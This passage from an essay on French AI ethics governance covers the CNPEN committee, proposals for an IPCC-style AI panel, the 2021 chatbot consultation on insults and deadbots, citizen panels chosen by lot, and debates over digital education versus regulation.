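By 2025 the emphasis had moved from cooperation to influence. When President Macron appointed Kirchner, the committee's press release presented ethics as a way to strengthen French and European influence. Germain had given the senators some support for this idea, saying that France was the first major military power to create a permanent body on the ethics of new defence technology and that other countries were already drawing inspiration from it.

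Ganascia said that activists had persuaded members of the European Parliament to pass a resolution against autonomous weapons, and that some members then recommended that the Commission stop funding defence projects that included AI. He thought this would be dramatic for Europe's industry and security, and suspected that the "mask of ethics" could serve the interests of competitors. Whether or not he was right about the competitors, an ethical position can reduce a country's power as well as win it admirers. A committee that values ethics for the influence it brings would have a reason to avoid such positions.

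### A climate panel for AI

The most ambitious plan for cooperation at the time was an AI equivalent of the IPCC, the body that assesses climate science for the world's governments. France, which then held the G7 presidency, had proposed it with Canada. Thomas Courbe, head of the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises, described it to the same inquiry on 12 June 2019 as a panel of recognised, independent experts who would guide states, particularly on ethics.

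Longuet did not like the idea. He said that thousands of experts work for the IPCC, but governments' representatives filter their findings until everyone can find something to agree with. He added that an international body that thinks independently ends up answerable only to itself and can drift towards apocalyptic talk. He feared that such experts on AI would be tempted to spread a compulsory worldwide orthodoxy. A fellow senator, André Gattolin, interjected that these remarks reflected only the rapporteur's views, and Longuet agreed.

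Courbe's colleague Mathieu Weill replied that the comparison with the IPCC was meant to catch attention. Some countries had reservations, he said, and it was not certain that anyone would adopt the plan. But he argued that governments needed a body with a strong scientific basis to anticipate the economic and social problems that AI would cause. His reply left open whom the panel would answer to.

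Longuet's two complaints are also in tension, because if governments filter the experts' findings, the experts are at least partly accountable to them. Anyone designing a panel has to choose how much government filtering and how little accountability to accept.

In 2020 Kirchner noted that an expert panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was emerging. That June, France, Canada and 13 other founding members launched the Global Partnership on AI, which brought experts together in working groups and partnered with the OECD in 2024. At the British AI safety summit in November 2023, governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which is closer to an IPCC assessment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and its first full edition came out in January 2025.

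In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly went further and decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, so states have a say in its membership. The panel's annual report is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, which is close to the role Kirchner gives to ethics committees. Governments can ignore the report, and to that extent the panel cannot impose the orthodoxy Longuet feared. His worry still has some force for countries with few AI experts of their own, which may have little else to rely on if the panel gets something wrong.

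## Public deliberation and education in digital ethics

Kirchner wanted ethics committees to advise the public as well as governments. In his February 2020 article, he wrote that digital ethics concerns everyone, even the "least-connected". A person without a smartphone still relies on digital technology, because others use it to supply electricity, manage water and run public administration.

A French welfare case shows this better than Kirchner's own examples. Didier Minot's association, Changer de Cap, helps people claim their social rights. In 2022 it asked its contacts about their problems with public services, expecting about ten replies, and received "an avalanche of calls for help", as Minot recounted in *IA : la voie citoyenne* (2025), the Conseil national du numérique's record of a public debate held just before the Paris AI summit. He said that if one piece of data was missing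 from a family benefits file, the software suspended the payments, and a member of staff might take weeks or months to decide the case. Claimants without a computer found it especially hard to fix the problem.

Kirchner thought people should know which values designers had built into such systems and who had ranked those values. In France, people often cannot find this out. At the same debate, the founders of a collective that monitors public algorithms said they had listed 72 algorithms that government bodies use. Only 4% of these had a published internal evaluation.

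Kirchner said that one of the pilot committee's two main goals was to publish opinions that would help people understand the issues and make up their own minds. He also wanted everyone concerned to take part in drafting the opinions, but admitted that finding ways to do this "is a challenge". He promised hearings and consultations, but did not explain how they would reach the least connected.

### The chatbot consultation

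The pilot committee (CNPEN) consulted mostly organisations and specialists. For its work on automated cars, it heard from manufacturers, transport operators and cities testing the vehicles, including Lyon and Rouen. For chatbots, it also invited the public to contribute and described the results in *Ethical issues of conversational agents* (2021).

The chatbot working group, which did not include Kirchner, began with three sets of hearings between February and May 2020. It heard a professor of medicine who specialises in sleep and addiction, a sociologist, and three people from a company that makes recruitment software. In July the committee published a questionnaire in French and English on 20 topics, including whether a chatbot's lie was more acceptable than a human's and whether a chatbot should report a user who insulted it. ISPR's *Call* (2020), a notice from a society of researchers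 on virtual presence, listed a deadline of 30 September. The committee later extended it to 31 October and eventually counted replies until January 2021.

The committee received 96 replies, some of them from groups. Many came from students, teachers and researchers, often in law or computer science. Others came from chatbot developers, bankers and consultants, and most of the rest from people in health, justice or digital regulation. Anyone could reply, but the committee had sent the call to universities and industry, so it mainly reached people who already knew something about the subject. The committee acknowledged that the replies were not representative. It discussed them in three working sessions rather than counting opinions.

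That was a sensible choice, since percentages from 96 volunteers would have meant little, while a single reply could contain a good argument. Some contributors saw nothing immoral in insulting a chatbot, which they considered no different from a car or a refrigerator. Others thought the insult degraded the person who said it and could become a habit. The committee leaned towards the second view, because people cannot entirely strip language of its human meaning. It recommended that chatbots neither return insults nor report them to an authority.

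Contributors disagreed even more sharply about "deadbots", chatbots that imitate a dead person. Some were fascinated by the chance to "cheat" death, while others saw an attack on human dignity. The committee recommended that legislators regulate deadbots, but only after an extensive ethical debate across society. Before that debate, it proposed some rules itself, such as requiring the dead person's consent and limiting how long a deadbot may operate.

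It is hard to tell how much the replies changed the opinion. The questionnaire, the nearest thing to an earlier draft, already covered insults, lies, manipulation, vulnerable people, work and the dead, and the opinion has sections on nearly all of these. The contributors therefore seem to have added arguments more than new topics. Their replies also revealed a disagreement that a committee of specialists might have missed. Developers thought a chatbot would inevitably give wrong information at times, whereas users regarded its mistakes as design failures.

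The call was also meant to make people aware of the ethical questions, according to CNPEN's press release on the opinion, *Agents conversationnels* (2021). Teachers used the questionnaire in their courses and some companies used it to start discussions among their staff, which nobody had planned. The committee concluded that people lacked practical tools for learning about the subject.

Kirchner told Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, that the committee wanted to "créer un standard" (create a standard) with the opinion. This is understandable given his earlier warning about de facto standards. But a standard is meant for others to follow, which goes further than helping people to form their own views. It therefore matters more who helped to write the opinion, and those who answered the call were mostly professionals.

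### Experts who listen and citizens who decide

The pilot committee's members wrote in the 2022 manifesto that a permanent committee would need independence to awaken, lead and inform citizens' thinking about digital technology. In the same book, by Germain and colleagues, Max Dauchet warned that organising a debate is extremely difficult, though it looks simple. He considered online consultations and the algorithms that analyse them only an aid, because putting the replies in perspective takes human judgment. He also wanted a visible and legitimate body to coordinate the debate, as the CCNE does for the life sciences.

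The CCNE's 2026 public consultation on bioethics, which included AI, comprised 118 hearings and 330 events with about 20,000 participants, according to its *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026*. The public was far more involved than in the chatbot consultation, but the committee's experts still wrote the opinion that followed, which was intended as a "compass" for the next bioethics law.

Online consultations reach many people cheaply. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the consultation company Make.org and its partners, including Sciences Po and the École normale supérieure, gathered the views of more than 11,000 people. Most were fairly open to AI, even in medical diagnosis, but wanted it to inform human decisions, not replace them. The organisers were pleased to find that citizens and experts agreed on most points.

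Between 9 December 2025 and 12 January 2026, France's new council on AI and digital technology used Agora, the government's consultation platform, to ask the public what the council should work on. The Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique, the government department for public service reform, published the results in *Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2026). Of the 6,122 participants, 45% were managers. The department also reported how manual workers feel about AI and their jobs, although they made up only 0.4% of participants, or about two dozen people.

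Its staff analysed the multiple-choice answers themselves. For the free-text answers, they used a government AI assistant to find recurring themes, and a person checked the result. This is close to what Dauchet recommended, but human judgment cannot recover the views of people who did not take part.

A lottery deals with that problem better, because it also selects people who would never have volunteered. In December 2021 the city of Rennes set up a council of about thirty citizens chosen by lot. When the council turned to AI in February 2023, its members first decided which issues mattered and then heard experts. They worked on security and justice from July 2023 to February 2024, and their report consisted more of points to watch than of recommendations. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an assembly that advises the government, also included citizens chosen by lot in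 its commission on AI. One of them, Martine D., said it was normal to feel some apprehension about such a complex subject, but that the hearings had taught her a lot.

The city of Paris heard more than 50 experts between March and September 2024, then consulted residents online and held a citizens' day in January 2025 with more than 700 participants.

The citizens did not make the final decision in any of these cases. The main difference is that the pilot committee set the agenda and wrote the conclusions for chatbots, whereas the citizens did both in Rennes.

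Experts should write the conclusions when the answer depends on how a system works. The chatbot committee, for instance, had to know that a language model can produce sentences that appear nowhere in its training data, so a deadbot, unlike a recording, can make a dead person appear to say things they never said. Experts can also give weight to a good argument that only one person has made, and they have time to check whether their recommendations are consistent with each other. Thirty citizens chosen by lot may lack that time, and they are as unelected as the experts.

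Citizens have a better claim than experts to decide which value should come first. A computer scientist knows more than a bus driver about encryption, but not about how much privacy to give up for convenience. Kirchner's question about who ranked the values also applies to his own committee. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, took a similar view in 2019, when it called for inclusive public debates on where persuasion becomes manipulation. Kirchner later left that question open.

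Citizens also have reason to want more than a chance to be heard. Minot said that the problems with family benefits had received wide media coverage without prompting the government to act. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État to abolish the algorithm that selects claimants for checks.

Kirchner's scheme leaves final decisions to elected politicians, but citizens could help write the advice. In the Agora consultation, 46% of participants wanted the council to include citizens chosen by lot in its working groups, and 35% wanted regular consultations. Kirchner's committee could include citizens in its own working groups fairly easily, since its predecessor already brought in outside experts. This would partly address the challenge he described in 2020.

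### Education and its limits

Education could improve all these forms of participation. In 2020 Kirchner hoped that the pilot committee and the CCNE would work together on the "education of all people from kindergarten to seniority". The pilot committee later asked public authorities to do more for training and education about the ethics of chatbots, and to study how chatbots affect pupils.

The permanent committee's official task is narrower, since its awareness workshops are meant "notably" for public authorities. In his Inserm slides of October 2025, Kirchner listed human weaknesses, such as trusting an answer because a machine calculated it. These would be a good start for school lessons, though he did not say in the slides what schools should teach or who should teach it.

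By then the committee had a working group on digital technology and young people. In February 2026 the CCNE (2026) issued a declaration on young people and social networks, with a press text that introduced both committees. Governments were already considering banning social media for minors. That June, Germany's ethics council rejected a general ban and challenged the basis of a French bill, according to Atlantico's *Majorité numérique* (2026).

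Some critics think education does not address the cause of the harm. Derrac (2026), in *Que peut l’éducation au numérique face aux défis*, argues that the main social networks are toxic because of their business models, algorithms and design. They earn money by holding people's attention, so they favour content that provokes a reaction. TikTok, for example, offers an endless stream of videos chosen to keep each user watching. Until companies change this, he writes, teaching individuals will be at best a bandage on a deep wound. Derrac produces teaching materials on digital technology himself, so he does not reject education entirely.

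The pilot committee's work on chatbots supports part of his argument. The committee observed that some people become emotionally involved with a chatbot even though they know it is a machine, and concluded that informing users was not enough. A lesson on how chatbots work would have the same limitation.

A commission on generative AI and vulnerability delivered its report to President Macron on 10 November 2026, according to Gènéthique's *Rapport de la commission « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026). In the text published by the Élysée, the president's office, the commission links the educational benefits of generative AI to how companies design the tools and how people use them, and finds that design choices increase the risks to mental health. Serena Villata and Célia Zolynski, two members of Kirchner's committee, sat on the commission.

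Derrac's argument is strongest where users have little choice. A teenager whose friends all use one network cannot easily leave it, even if a teacher has explained the algorithm well. The argument is weaker where people can act on what they learn, as when an adult decides not to put a smart speaker in the bedroom. Education also helps voters see why a rule is necessary and judge whether it works.

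Participants in the Agora consultation supported both education and regulation. They could choose several priorities for the state, and 58% chose raising awareness and training the population, while 54% chose tougher penalties for companies that break the rules. Only 3% wanted to leave companies to regulate themselves. The pilot committee had also combined education and regulation. For toys that contain chatbots, it recommended that public authorities regulate them according to their effects on children's language, emotions and cultural development, rather than relying on parents to learn about the risks.
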